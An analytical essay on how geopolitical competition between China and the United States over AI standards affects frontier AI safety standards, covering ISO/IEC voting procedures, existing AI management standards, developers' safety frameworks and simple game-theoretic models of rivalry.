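# Whether geopolitical competition over AI standards helps or hinders frontier AI safety standards

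## How international standards are made and why states compete over them

A technical standard is a document of agreed rules or guidelines for repeated use. Some standards fix dimensions, such as those of a shipping container or a bank card. Others describe how an organisation should test a product or manage a risk. Most are voluntary, and for decades Western governments left industry to write them. The United States Studies Centre's *Standards Development Organisations in an era of strategic competition* (2024) traces the end of this approach to the dispute over 5G mobile networks in the 2010s, after which governments began to treat standards for artificial intelligence, quantum computing and electric vehicles as a national interest too. The rivalry is mainly between China on one side and the United States and its allies on the other. How it affects safety standards for frontier AI, the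 most capable general-purpose models at a given time, is an open question, and the answer depends a good deal on how standards are made.

### How a voluntary document gains force

The usual definition of a standard comes from ISO/IEC Guide 2, a vocabulary document by the two largest international standards bodies. Paraphrased, a standard is a document, agreed by consensus and approved by a recognised body, that gives rules, guidelines or characteristics for common and repeated use, to bring the best degree of order to some activity. Roberts and Ziosi adopt this narrow sense in *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?* because the wider ones include almost any influential document, including those produced by business consortia and open-source communities. The narrow sense excludes a frontier safety framework, which is a developer's own published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests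 for and what it does when a model shows them.

Standards are voluntary until something else makes them binding, most directly a law that requires compliance. Under the EU's AI Act, by contrast, a company that follows the standards being written by the European bodies CEN and CENELEC will have a presumption of conformity. This means that regulators treat it as complying with the Act unless there is evidence to the contrary. Many of these European standards derive from ISO and IEC ones, so wording agreed by an international committee can end up having legal effect in the EU.

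Standards can spread commercially, through contracts and certification. An auditor certifies that a firm meets a standard, and customers start to ask for the certificate. In industries with a few dominant buyers, their demands can change the behaviour of a whole supply chain. Roberts and Ziosi expect a weaker effect in AI, because firms in every sector buy the same general-purpose models and no single buyer has as much leverage.

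Trade law adds a third source of pressure. Under Article 2.4 of the World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade, member states must base their technical regulations on international standards where these exist, unless a standard would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate policy aim. This exception is broad, and in practice states do diverge. The agreement also covers goods rather than services, so it is uncertain how far it applies to AI models that firms sell as an online service. A WTO committee has set six principles for deciding whether a standard counts as international, including transparency, openness and consensus. A standard written by a closed group of allies would be unlikely to meet the openness principle.

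### The bodies and who votes in them

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) are private organisations whose members are national standards bodies. Their joint committee for information technology, JTC 1, has a subcommittee for artificial intelligence, SC 42, which held its first meeting in Beijing in April 2018. *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, 2025) lists 49 participating and 26 observing national members in September 2025, more than 800 experts, 40 published documents and 61 projects under way. Participating members (P-members) must vote and contribute, while observers may comment and attend.

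Other bodies have different electorates, and the differences matter for anyone choosing where to take a proposal.

| Body | What it is | Who votes |
|---|---|---|
| ISO and IEC | Private international bodies made up of national standards bodies | One vote per country |
| SC 42 | Joint ISO and IEC committee for AI | One vote per participating country; all national bodies may vote on late drafts |
| ITU (International Telecommunication Union) | United Nations agency | Member states; firms may join and submit proposals |
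| IEEE (Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers) | US-based professional association with a standards arm | Individual engineers or member organisations, depending on the project |
| 3GPP | Partnership of regional telecoms bodies that writes mobile network specifications | Member firms and institutes, where consensus fails |
| CEN and CENELEC | European counterparts of ISO and IEC | National members, with weighted votes |
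| ANSI (American National Standards Institute) | Private US member of ISO, and of IEC through a national committee | Casts the one US vote |
| INCITS | US committee for information technology standards, which prepares US positions for JTC 1 | Member organisations, many of them firms |
| NIST (National Institute of Standards and Technology) | US government agency | No membership vote; it issues its own voluntary guidance |
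| SAC (Standardization Administration of China) | Chinese government agency | Casts China's one vote in ISO and IEC |
| TC260 | China's national committee for cybersecurity standards, including many on AI safety | Its appointed members; SAC approves and publishes national standards |

In Europe, where votes are weighted, members must also withdraw any national standard that conflicts with a full European Standard, according to Standards Norway's training text *Opplæringstrinn II* (2020). Neither ISO nor IEC binds countries that strongly.

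Standards bodies also differ in reputation. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) judges SC 42 the most active and established venue for AI standards and considers IEEE too dependent on US-based participants to be truly international. It also repeats complaints that ITU's loose procedures let through weak or politically motivated proposals.

*China's Approach to AI Standardisation* (Zhu, 2024) argues that both the state and industry shape Chinese standards, so the Chinese and American rows of the table are not a simple contrast between state and industry. SAC is part of the government, and an institute under the industry ministry houses the secretariats of the main AI committees, but research institutes and private companies drafted the national AI standards that Zhu examined. The state sets direction at the start and approves the result at the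 end, while enterprises do most of the work in between.

The person in a country's seat may work for a foreign company. When ANSI's *National Experts Sought for New Standards Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2018) announced SC 42, the chair, Wael William Diab, was a senior director at the Chinese firm Huawei. ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024) lists Diab under the United States.

### From proposal to publication

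Suppose a government wants an international standard for testing AI models for dangerous abilities. The procedure below comes from the *ISO/IEC Directives, Part 1*, in the edition that took effect on 5 October 2026 (ISO/IEC, 2026).

A government cannot propose a standard to SC 42 directly. The proposal can come from its national standards body, the committee's secretariat, another committee, or an outside organisation with the highest grade of liaison status. ISO gives that status to organisations including IEEE, ITU, the European Commission and the OECD, which can also comment and send experts but cannot vote. The proposer supplies a first draft, or at least an outline, and nominates the project leader. Influencing a standard takes the least effort at this stage, because later drafts start from the proposer's text and the committee has to take the proposer's nominee into account.

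The participating members then vote in a ballot that normally lasts 12 weeks. Two-thirds of those voting must approve, and in a committee of SC 42's size at least five of the countries in favour must also promise experts. If all 49 members vote, 33 votes in favour can pass the proposal and 17 against can block it. Abstentions do not count, and neither does a "no" without a written reason. In ISO's *TMB Communiqué No. 83* (2026), the board that oversees technical work declined to set a minimum turnout, so a proposal that most countries ignore can pass with a handful of votes if five of the countries in favour promise experts. A state that cannot find 17 opponents may still stop a project by persuading its likely supporters that they have no experts to spare.

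The accepted project goes to a working group, where experts turn the outline into a working draft. National bodies appoint these experts, but the experts serve in a personal capacity and the group works by consensus. ISO accepts that they have interests to protect and does not consider pressing those interests a conflict of interest in itself. Firms benefit most from taking part at this stage, because their engineers can write the text the firms will later have to comply with. A multinational may also have several employees in the group. The United States Studies Centre gives the example of an American company with technical staff in London, Frankfurt, Singapore and Sydney, each of whom could join through the local national body.

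The convenors who run working group meetings must set national positions aside, as must the committee's chair and secretariat, but influence over the agenda presumably still has some value. In November 2024, the convenors of SC 42's five working groups came from Canada, the United States, Ireland, Japan and China. ANSI holds the committee's secretariat.

Next the committee circulates the draft to its members for comment, for eight weeks by default and 16 at most, and must respond to every comment. It can circulate further drafts until the chair judges that there is consensus. ISO/IEC define consensus as general agreement, with no sustained opposition on substantial issues from any important part of the interests concerned, after an effort to reconcile the arguments. Consensus need not be unanimous, and under the rules sustained opposition is explicitly not a veto. The leadership has to hear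 the objectors and try in good faith to resolve their objections. If that fails, it can record the opposition and proceed, and the objectors can appeal. If it is unclear whether there is consensus, a two-thirds vote may settle the matter.

Delay is easiest here because comments take little effort to write but a lot to answer. Any two participating members can also force a discussion at a meeting if they disagree with the secretariat's plan to move a draft forward.

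The enquiry draft then goes to every national body in ISO and IEC, inside or outside the committee, for a 12-week vote. To pass, it needs the support of at least two-thirds of the participating members voting, and no more than a quarter of all votes cast can be negative. If only SC 42's 49 participating members voted, 13 negative votes would defeat the draft under the quarter rule, though votes from countries outside the committee would change that number. The two-thirds rule alone would require 17. A negative vote counts only if technical comments come with it, so a government whose real objection is political has to express it in technical terms or find allies who have technical objections of their own.

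If the draft passes and needs no technical changes, it goes straight to publication. If it passes but needs technical changes, the national bodies vote again, over six weeks and with the same two thresholds, on a final text whose substance the committee can no longer change. If either vote fails, the committee may send out another draft or publish a Technical Specification instead, a lesser type of document for work that does not yet have full agreement.

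This process takes time even when nobody obstructs it. The default voting and comment periods total 38 weeks, not counting drafting. Committees used to choose among development tracks of 18, 24 or 36 months and could switch if they fell behind. ISO/TC 154's *change of development period for ISO 7372(UNTDED)* (2024) records one such switch, from 24 months to 36, after the project leader concluded that 24 were not enough. ISO (2026) abolished the tracks. A project now has 36 months from registration to reach the final approval stage, with one possible extension of up to 12 months, and the central office cancels projects that miss the limit. SC 42 approved the project plan for ISO/IEC 42001, its standard for AI management systems, in October 2020, and the standard appeared in 2023.

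A project also lapses if it has not reached the enquiry stage six months before its deadline, so opponents who can keep a draft in committee for 30 months may end the project without winning a vote. It is too early to know whether anyone has tried this under the new rules.

### What states want from standards

The oldest motive is income from patents. When a standard requires a patented technique, every firm that follows the standard needs a licence, so the patent's owner collects royalties from its competitors. These royalties mattered greatly in mobile telephony, and they help explain why standard-setting, once a subject for engineers, became political with 5G.

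A related and probably more general motive is cost. A firm whose products already match the standard avoids the redesign that its foreign rivals must pay for. Zhu adds that once a regulator writes a standard into its rules, firms must meet it to enter that market, which gives the country that led the drafting a head start there.

Standards raise security concerns because the same technology now serves civilian and military users. Governments dislike depending on networks or software built to specifications a rival shaped, and worry about what their own experts might reveal in technical discussions. The United States Studies Centre recommends clearer instructions on what experts may discuss in standards meetings about dual-use technologies.

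States also compete for prestige, which is hard to separate from values. A 2018 white paper by the China Electronics Standardization Institute described AI standardisation as still in its infancy and therefore an opening for China to lead. Zhu reads this as an ambition to move from following norms to making them, in a field where Western countries had not yet settled the institutions. The United States uses similar language. Its 2023 national standards strategy calls for standards that "reflect our values" and help American industry compete. That year, the Quad (Australia, India, Japan and the United States) asked that "our shared democratic values" inform standards for critical technologies.

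Governments have acted on these words, at least by seeking posts in standards bodies. China held 21 ISO secretariats and convenorships in 1998 and 373 in 2023, according to the United States Studies Centre. Members of the OECD, mostly rich democracies, still held 84% of such posts in 2023, and China remained under-represented relative to its patents and scientific papers. The Centre found no sign yet that any state had captured ISO or IEC. These counts are better evidence of who is seeking influence than of who has it, because the bodies do not publish voting patterns or submission rates, and a small, well-prepared delegation can achieve more than a large one.

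### Five outcomes to look for

Whether competition helps or hinders safety standards is too broad a question to test. It becomes manageable when split into competition's effects on five things whose changes leave some evidence: resources, content, pace, participation and adoption.

Resources are the people and money that go into safety projects. Competition helps if it leads governments and firms that would have stayed away to pay qualified experts to work on these projects. It hinders if those experts work instead on projects with a commercial or national benefit, which is called crowding out. Total membership is a poor measure of either effect. SC 42 has grown a great deal since December 2020, when ISO recorded 31 participating members, 16 observing members and six published standards. But AI also became far more important over those years, which may explain the growth, and membership totals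 don't measure how many people worked on the risks of frontier models.

A standard's content is what its text requires. If rivalry improves content, each side would find flaws in the other's proposals, and the resulting standard would contain requirements that an auditor can check. These might include a capability threshold, which is a stated level of dangerous ability at which a developer must add safeguards or stop. Signs of harm would be safety topics that never reach a ballot, or wording so vague that every delegation can accept it.

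The pace of standard-setting can be measured by the months from a project's registration to publication, and by the number of repeat drafts, failed ballots and cancelled projects. A rival's draft may speed up a committee's work, and organised objection may stall it. Any assessment of pace also has to consider content, because a standard that is published quickly but requires nothing does not improve safety.

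Participation means which countries and firms take part, above all those that build frontier models. ISO, IEC and ITU are universal bodies, open to all countries, and rivals still meet there. ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2026) lists China, Russia and the United States among the participating members for a plenary in São Paulo in May 2026. Competition helps if fear of losing influence keeps all sides involved. It hinders if one side leaves, if the other shuts it out, or if the work moves to an allied venue, where a group of politically aligned states, or firms based in them, writes standards or guidance without China.

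Adoption is the last stage and matters most for actual safety. Rivalry would help if it led states to invest in a standard, because they would then have reason to write it into their own laws and purchasing rules and promote it abroad. It would do harm if two blocs each recognised only their own standards, or if developers treated the other side's standards as a foreign imposition. Roberts and Ziosi interviewed 50 specialists in AI standards, who said that uptake of international AI standards was already generally weak, with ISO/IEC 42001 as an exception, and attributed this partly to overlap with guidance from industry consortia and government institutes. No public dataset records who follows which standard. Poor adoption of a future frontier safety standard would therefore be weak evidence about the effect of rivalry, unless adoption differed between the blocs or fell after one of them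 had turned against the standard.

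## What AI safety standards require and what they leave out for frontier models

Three of the standards SC 42 has published deal with the harm an AI system might do. ISO/IEC 42001 covers how an organisation manages its AI work as a whole, ISO/IEC 23894 how it manages risk, and ISO/IEC 42005 how it assesses a system's effects on people and society. They apply to AI of any kind, from a model that scores loan applications to a general-purpose chatbot, and none of them sets a capability threshold. Frontier developers have set such thresholds in their own safety frameworks. A formal standard for frontier AI would have to combine thresholds like these with the processes in the ISO/IEC standards, and experts still disagree about some of the science it would need.

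### What the three standards ask for

ISO/IEC 42001 has the same structure as ISO's older standards for quality management and information security. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, 2026) describes it as a cycle of planning, acting, checking and correcting. The organisation decides which of its activities the management system covers, makes its leaders responsible, assesses the risks, puts controls in place and reviews whether they work. One annex lists 38 controls under nine objectives, and another lists common sources of AI risk, such as a model's performance drifting over time. The organisation must also assess the impact of any system that could seriously affect individuals, groups or society.

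ISO/IEC 23894 goes into more detail on risk, adapting ISO's general risk standard, ISO 31000, to AI. Before assessing risks, the organisation should decide how it will define and measure the consequences and likelihood of an event, and how it will treat several risks that occur together. It then looks for risks, estimates how large they are, compares them with its criteria and reduces those it cannot accept. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) notes that top management keeps ultimate responsibility throughout. ISO 31000 defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". The objectives are the organisation's own, so lost sales can count as a risk alongside injury to the public.

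ISO/IEC 42005, published in 2025, deals mainly with harm to other people. It gives guidance on the impact assessment that ISO/IEC 42001 requires. In that assessment, the organisation describes the system and its intended uses, identifies whom the system could affect, and records foreseeable benefits and harms, including harm from failure or misuse.

Only 42001 can lead to a certificate, because it consists of requirements that an outside auditor can check. The other two, 23894 and 42005, are guidance, though a firm may well use them to prepare for a 42001 audit. Accredited certification bodies issue the certificates, which usually last three years, with a surveillance audit every year.

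### What an auditor would check at a frontier developer

Suppose a company training a frontier model suspects that the model could help an untrained person make a biological weapon, and applies for certification under ISO/IEC 42001. The auditor begins with the scope of the management system, which the company proposes. The scope might include all research and product work, or only the service that customers buy. If it includes only the service, the audit could leave out the model's training almost entirely, so anyone relying on the certificate needs to read the scope printed on it.

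If training is in scope, the auditor asks for the company's AI policy, its method for assessing risk, and the names and qualifications of the people responsible. The company also has to show which of the 38 controls it uses and justify leaving any out. The auditor then samples records and interviews staff to see whether the company does what its documents describe. For example, the auditor might check whether the biological tests in the company's own procedure took place and whether the results reached the person who had to approve the next stage of training. If staff skipped a test without explanation, the auditor records a nonconformity, which the company has to deal with to obtain or keep the certificate.

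The auditor would not run the biological tests or judge whether they were hard enough. A weak test, in which the model gets few attempts and no useful tools, can miss abilities that a determined user would bring out, but 42001 has no rule on attempts or tools. The auditor also would not decide how much biological ability is too much. The company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, and a company with lax criteria can probably pass if it applies them consistently. Dhiman points out that the definition of unacceptable risk has to come from outside the standard, whether from the context, a contract or, in the EU, the law.

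Certification covers an organisation's processes and does not approve individual models for release. A frontier developer may release several models between yearly audits. The audit report normally stays private, so outsiders learn that the company passed but little about what the auditor found. Certification does make it harder for a company to ignore its own rules unnoticed, which is more useful if the rules are good.

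### How frontier safety frameworks differ

Frontier developers wrote their frameworks to provide rules for specific dangers. The Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, dates the first frameworks to late that year, when Anthropic and OpenAI each published a policy. It argues that conventional risk management may not be adequate for the most severe risks, partly because developers have to prepare for abilities that no model has yet. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks, and four more have since made the same promise. Twelve had done so by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). None of the twelve is Chinese, though China's TC260 has written its own framework.

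Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues compared the 2025 frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with several risk and safety standards, including ISO/IEC 23894, ISO 31000, ISO/IEC Guide 51 (which advises committees on how to cover safety in the standards they write) and ISO 14971 (on risk management for medical devices). They did not examine ISO/IEC 42001 in detail because it covers more than risk. The table shows the main differences.

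| Step | Risk and safety standards | Frontier safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | Top management is accountable, an oversight body supervises, and both need enough resources | A named officer or committee decides, usually with senior approval; most frameworks are vague on resources |
| Finding risks | A process for finding any foreseeable risk, including the limits of what the organisation knows | Mostly a list fixed in advance, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks |
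| Setting limits | Criteria based on the likelihood and severity of harm | Capability thresholds, usually descriptions in words |
| Analysing risks | Several methods, leading to an estimate of the risk | Mainly tests of the model, in some cases with early signs that trigger fuller tests |
| Deciding | A comparison of the risk with the criteria, under Guide 51 both before and after safeguards | A choice of safeguards, or a decision to delay or stop, depending on the threshold |
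| Reducing risks | General advice, a plan for each measure and a check on the risk that remains | Specific measures, such as misuse filters and staged release, with few details on how the company will carry them out |
| Outside scrutiny | Consultation, but seldom independent testing | Independent tests at some companies |

Safety standards in other industries and AI developers' frameworks both make someone responsible, call for an assessment before important decisions, and provide for revision. They differ most on how to decide that a risk is too high. US aviation rules allow less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, which limits risk by both severity and frequency. A capability threshold describes only what a model can do. To estimate the risk, a developer would also need to know how many people might misuse the capability, what else they would need, and how much damage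 would follow. The frameworks rarely connect capability to risk in this way, and they give little explanation for where they set their thresholds. Anthropic was among the most explicit, having loosely modelled its levels on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous pathogens. It is also unclear whether a given tier means the same amount of risk in cybersecurity as in biology.

There is still a good case for the companies' approach. Nobody has accident statistics for AI-assisted biological attacks, and an invented probability would look more precise than it was. A developer can at least test for an ability before anyone uses it to cause harm. Evaluation triggers make this more practical. Microsoft looks for early signs of a dangerous capability and runs deeper tests if it finds them, while Anthropic starts with a lighter assessment and does a fuller one if needed. Guide 51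 gives detailed advice on risk analysis but has no equivalent to these triggers. Such triggers suit frontier models well because a model's abilities can change a lot during a single training run, and a yearly review would come too late.

Listing risks in advance ensures that a developer considers biological weapons, whereas a company using ISO/IEC 23894 has to think of that risk itself. But risks that aren't on the list get less attention. OpenAI's 2025 framework covered a risk only if it was plausible, measurable, severe, new and either instantaneous or irremediable, so it would exclude harm that builds up slowly and that society could still put right.

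Some companies also made commitments on reporting serious incidents, which ISO/IEC 23894, ISO 31000 and Guide 51 do not explicitly address. The standards are stronger than the companies' commitments on whether a safeguard is sufficient and how much risk remains once it is in place. Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues recommend a standard that combines the strengths of both, with thresholds based on likelihood and severity and a predefined list of the decisions a result can trigger. Their evidence covers only what five companies had published, and those companies may do more internally.

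Developers' own frameworks can acquire legal force without first becoming a standard. Under California's frontier AI law, SB 53, companies design their own risk practices and disclose them. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) identifies how detailed the frameworks must be as one of the choices the state faces in implementing the law. A formal standard could supply that detail, which would give its writers some influence over what the law means in practice.

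### Where experts do not yet agree

Standards committees work by consensus, so they have trouble writing firm requirements where experts disagree. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) reviews the literature on each stage of risk management and lists 39 unresolved problems. It attributes eight to a lack of scientific or technical consensus, 19 to a poor fit between frontier AI and established risk management, and 12 to failures to implement what experts already accept.

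Five of the eight scientific problems concern how to find out what the risk is:

- Capability tests are hard to reproduce. Small changes in the wording of a prompt can alter the result, and testers may give a model less computing time, fewer attempts or weaker tools than its later users will have.
- A test result is a poor guide to harm in the real world. Most tests examine one model in isolation, whereas real tasks have unclear goals and involve other people and systems.
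- Outside assessors need deep access to a model, since tests that use only its outputs miss some risks. Deeper access makes theft and leaks more likely, and there is no agreement on where to draw the line.
- Risk models, which trace the steps from an ability to an actual harm, have little history to draw on and may miss ways in which risks interact.
- Investigators lack an accepted way to trace harmful output back to the model that produced it while protecting privacy and trade secrets.

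The other three are about whether safeguards work. Many safeguards are so new that nobody has a record of how they perform in use. Machine unlearning, for example, tries to remove dangerous knowledge from a trained model. It suppresses the knowledge in most situations, but a skilled attacker can often recover it with the right prompts or further training. Methods that steer a model's behaviour while it is running also have gaps and unintended side effects, and Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues do not think these methods can yet support a meaningful assurance of safety.

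These disagreements make a capability threshold hard to standardise. A committee might agree that developers must stop when a model reaches a certain level of biological ability, yet have no accepted test for whether it has. A more modest standard would require developers to report the tools, attempts and computing time they used in their tests. That would take far less agreement and let others judge whether a test was any good.

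The same disagreements make it harder to judge the effects of rivalry. If an international standard for frontier AI were vague about test methods, scientific uncertainty would be enough to explain it, without supposing that China or the United States had weakened the text. The specialists whom Roberts and Ziosi interviewed also cited the lack of settled science as an obstacle. Vagueness about incident reports would be more suspicious, because Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues classify the lack of a common definition of a reportable incident as a problem of implementation. They classify developers' uneven use of thresholds the same way. Their classification is a matter of judgement, however, and they do not present the list as exhaustive. An area with few listed problems may be one that researchers have explored less.

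In July, five months after that paper came out, an international network of government AI institutes, including those of the United States and the United Kingdom, completed its first guidance on best practice, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Some agreement on testing is therefore possible. But in October the British institute judged, in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), that advances in AI capabilities had outpaced several practices for managing risk, especially as risks now appear earlier, during development. It hopes to work with developers to establish best practice that could later inform formal standards.

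Frontier AI practice is still far from full safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Several older industries rely on them. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues question whether the method suits a technology that changes so quickly, because a well-made argument about known risks can give false confidence about unknown ones. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It describes full safety cases as an aspiration and acknowledges that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power would be hard.

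### The American project on frontier risks

The United States has a formal standards project specifically for frontier AI, INCITS 594202x, *Framework for Managing Unique Risks from Frontier AI*. ANSI's *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) called for participants on 16 June. The project covers the most advanced general-purpose systems and their distinctive risks to public safety and security, such as help with cyberattacks or biological threats. The framework is meant to cover the whole risk management cycle, so it could in principle combine developers' thresholds with the more systematic process of the ISO standards.

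INCITS, the US committee for information technology standards, is running the project. ANSI did not name a sponsor, but the Frontier Model Forum appears to be closely involved. The forum's executive director, Chris Meserole, endorsed the project in the announcement and was due to moderate a session on it at ANSI's July summit, with experts from Microsoft, NIST and the University of California, Berkeley. ANSI did not say how far along the project is, but it was still inviting people to join in June, which suggests it is at an early stage. INCITS does not appear to have released a draft since.

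ANSI has not announced whether the framework is meant for ISO/IEC. The United States could propose it there, because INCITS already prepares American positions for SC 42's parent committee. If the United States proposed it to SC 42, and enough countries backed the project and promised experts, other countries would be amending an American text.

The Forum has already asked for this route for another document, NIST's "zero draft" on AI testing. Zero drafts are early versions of standards that NIST hopes formal bodies will take up. In September 2025, the Frontier Model Forum (2025) commented on the outline and urged NIST to feed the draft into SC 42 so that testing practices would be compatible worldwide. It wanted the new guidance to extend existing ISO/IEC standards, not replace them.

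The Forum's main technical request to NIST was for separate guidance on advanced general-purpose AI. It compared a general-purpose model with one that diagnoses pneumonia from X-rays, which takes one kind of image and gives a narrow range of answers, so its developers know roughly what to test. A general-purpose model accepts almost any request, and nobody can list beforehand everything it might do. Tests for biological or cyber risks therefore have to start from an account of how someone could cause harm, and they need specialists in those fields. The Forum also asked NIST to distinguish between a model and the finished system around it, since safeguards added later can change how the system behaves.

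This is a strong argument for writing a standard specific to frontier AI. But the Forum also wants NIST to draw on the Forum's technical reports, which describe its member companies' practices. Developers know more than anyone about testing their models, yet a standard based on what they already do would require little change from them.

Marginal risk is the danger a model adds to what people can already do without it, and the Forum told NIST that measuring it is often crucial. This is sensible because a model that repeats the contents of a library book adds little danger. But Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues found that developers use different baselines, including their own earlier models and those of competitors. If every company compares its new model with a rival's latest, each release can appear to add little risk while the total keeps growing. A standard could prevent this by setting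 a common baseline, which companies have little reason to do on their own.

American work on frontier standards has since spread beyond INCITS. On 15 September 2026 OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on an industry standards body modelled on the US regulator for brokers and investment firms (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). Six days later, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* proposed linking national and international frontier standards under American leadership. In October the White House and several leading developers released a voluntary Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Londono's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (2026) describes it as a path towards self-regulation. American companies and officials could therefore settle many of the requirements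 among themselves before any text reaches SC 42, where China has a vote.

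## Why rivalry may affect safety standards differently from compatibility standards

Governments came to treat standards as a contest during the dispute over 5G, which relies largely on compatibility standards, the kind that let products work together. Safety standards such as capability thresholds are meant to limit harm, some of which would fall on people in other countries. Political scientists have long treated compatibility and harm reduction as separate problems, and there are good reasons to expect rivalry to affect them differently.

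### Connecting products and limiting harm

*International "Standards" and International Governance* (Abbott and Snidal, 2000) contrasts two ways in which one party's choice affects others. With a compatibility standard, each additional user makes the standard more useful to the rest, as in a telephone network. This creates a coordination game, in which everyone wants to do what the others do, and once most have settled on a standard, nobody gains by leaving it. Pollution creates a prisoner's dilemma instead. A factory that installs a filter bears the whole cost, while its neighbours get much of the cleaner air. Each factory therefore does better without a filter whatever the others do, though all would be better off if all had one.

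Abbott and Snidal also separate the effects of technology from those of public policy. Roberts and Ziosi apply this scheme to AI and find little demand for standards that connect AI systems, because one company's model seldom has to work with another's. Most standards work has aimed to reduce harm or to ease the problems caused by differences between countries' laws. Companies adopt compatibility standards with little prompting because these open up markets, but they usually adopt standards that limit harm only under pressure from regulators or customers, or to protect their reputation. A frontier safety standard would therefore be hard to get adopted even if the United States and China were on excellent terms.

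Some standards serve both safety and compatibility. When a fire destroyed much of Baltimore's historic centre in the early twentieth century, crews came from as far away as New York but mostly stood idle because their hoses did not fit the city's hydrants. Büthe and Mattli (2010), in *Standards for global markets*, use the story to show that standardisation can matter for public safety. But a standard for hose couplings is still a compatibility standard, and no city gains by using an unusual coupling.

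### Conflict over whose standard wins

Coordination often involves conflict. In *Global Communications and National Power* (1991), the political scientist Stephen Krasner examined the rules for broadcasting, the radio spectrum, telecommunications and satellite observation. Several possible deals would have benefited every state, but states disagreed over which to choose because each deal divided the gains differently. Relative power explained the outcomes. Where no state could get its way alone, as with the spectrum, states created common rules and changed them as the balance of power shifted. Where power was lopsided and states disagreed on basic principles, as in broadcasting, they created no common rules.

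Mattli and Büthe (2003), in *Setting International Standards*, start from a similar game, in which both sides want a common standard but each prefers its own. They doubt that power alone decides the outcome. Firms also need to hear about a proposal early and present a single national position, and some countries' institutions make this easier than others. European countries usually have one national standards body, organised much like ISO and IEC. The United States has hundreds of bodies that compete with one another and treat news of foreign proposals as something to sell to members.

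Their evidence is a 2001–2002 survey that drew 1,385 responses from standards managers in the United States, Germany, Spain, Sweden and the United Kingdom. American firms were more likely than European ones to report that the first proposals for international standards differed from their own practice. A theory based on power alone would not predict this difference, because the United States and Europe were about equally powerful. Only 52% of American firms thought standards should be developed primarily at the international level, compared with 93% of European firms. Firms on both sides of the Atlantic rated early involvement as the main reason for success. The survey is an uncertain guide to AI because it is old, records what firms believed, and covers industries such as steel and chemicals. If the explanation is right, though, China's hierarchical standards system should suit ISO and IEC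 better than the American one does.

Safety standards can cause the same kind of dispute. In 1986 Japan's Consumer Product Safety Association adopted a design standard for skis at the request of the country's young ski industry. The official reason for the standard, which no foreign manufacturer met, was that Japanese snow was different. A dispute over a safety standard may therefore be about market share and have little to do with safety.

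Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, argues that in most international cooperation, states first bargain over which deal to adopt and then have to make one another keep it. In SC 42, national standards bodies bargain over the text, but the committee cannot enforce a voluntary standard. A national body can vote for a strict text that its country's developers then ignore, so agreement in committee is weak evidence that developers will comply.

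### Three illustrative games

Three simple games with invented numbers illustrate how rivalry could change these incentives. Each game has two sides, and each side values an outcome at its own payoff minus *r* times its rival's payoff. A side with *r* = 0 cares only about its own payoff. If *r* = 1 for both sides and they gain equally, neither side values the outcome any more than before.

With a **compatibility standard**, each side has its own technical design. If both use the same one, the side that designed it gets 3 and the other gets 2. If they use different designs, both get 0. The less favoured side values agreement at 2 − 3*r*, so it agrees until *r* exceeds 2/3. Above that level it would rather keep its own design, and the market splits. 3GPP settled a contest of this general kind when it chose polar codes, a technique that Huawei backed, for part of 5G. Dividing the gains more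 evenly makes agreement easier. If the winner licensed its patents cheaply enough for each side to end up with 2.5, both would prefer agreement at any *r* below 1.

Suppose adopting a safeguard lowers a side's own payoff by 2 but raises both sides' payoffs by 1.5. If both adopt it, each gets 3 − 2 = 1. If neither does, both get 0. But a side that drops the safeguard saves 2 and loses only 1.5, so it gains 0.5 whatever the rival does. It also deprives the rival of 1.5. A competitive side that gives the rival's losses a weight of *r* counts this as a further gain of 1.5*r*, which brings its total gain from not complying to 0.5 + 1.5*r*. The two sides therefore face a prisoner's dilemma even without rivalry, and rivalry increases the incentive not to comply.

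A **home-benefit safeguard** also costs 2, but gives its adopter 2.5 and the rival 0.5. Complying raises each side's payoff by 0.5, so its value to the adopter is 0.5 − 0.5*r*. Rivalry lowers that value, but complying is still better than refusing for any *r* below 1.

The table gives the value to one side of agreeing or complying, compared with refusing.

| Game | *r* = 0 | *r* = 0.5 | *r* = 0.8 |
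|---|---|---|---|
| Compatibility standard (less favoured side) | 2 | 0.5 | −0.4 |
| Shared-benefit safeguard | −0.5 | −1.25 | −1.7 |
| Home-benefit safeguard | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.1 |

Each safeguard takes 2 from the side that adopts it and produces total benefits of 3, so if both sides adopt the same one, each ends up with 1. The safeguards differ only in who benefits. Rivalry's effect depends on that difference, so it isn't always worse for safety standards than for compatibility standards. At *r* = 0.8, for example, the home-benefit safeguard survives while the compatibility agreement breaks down. In general, a side complies when its net benefit is greater than *r* times the rival's benefit. If a safeguard hurts the rival, rivalry becomes a reason to adopt it. *r* is presumably lower among allies, which is one argument for writing safety standards in allied venues.

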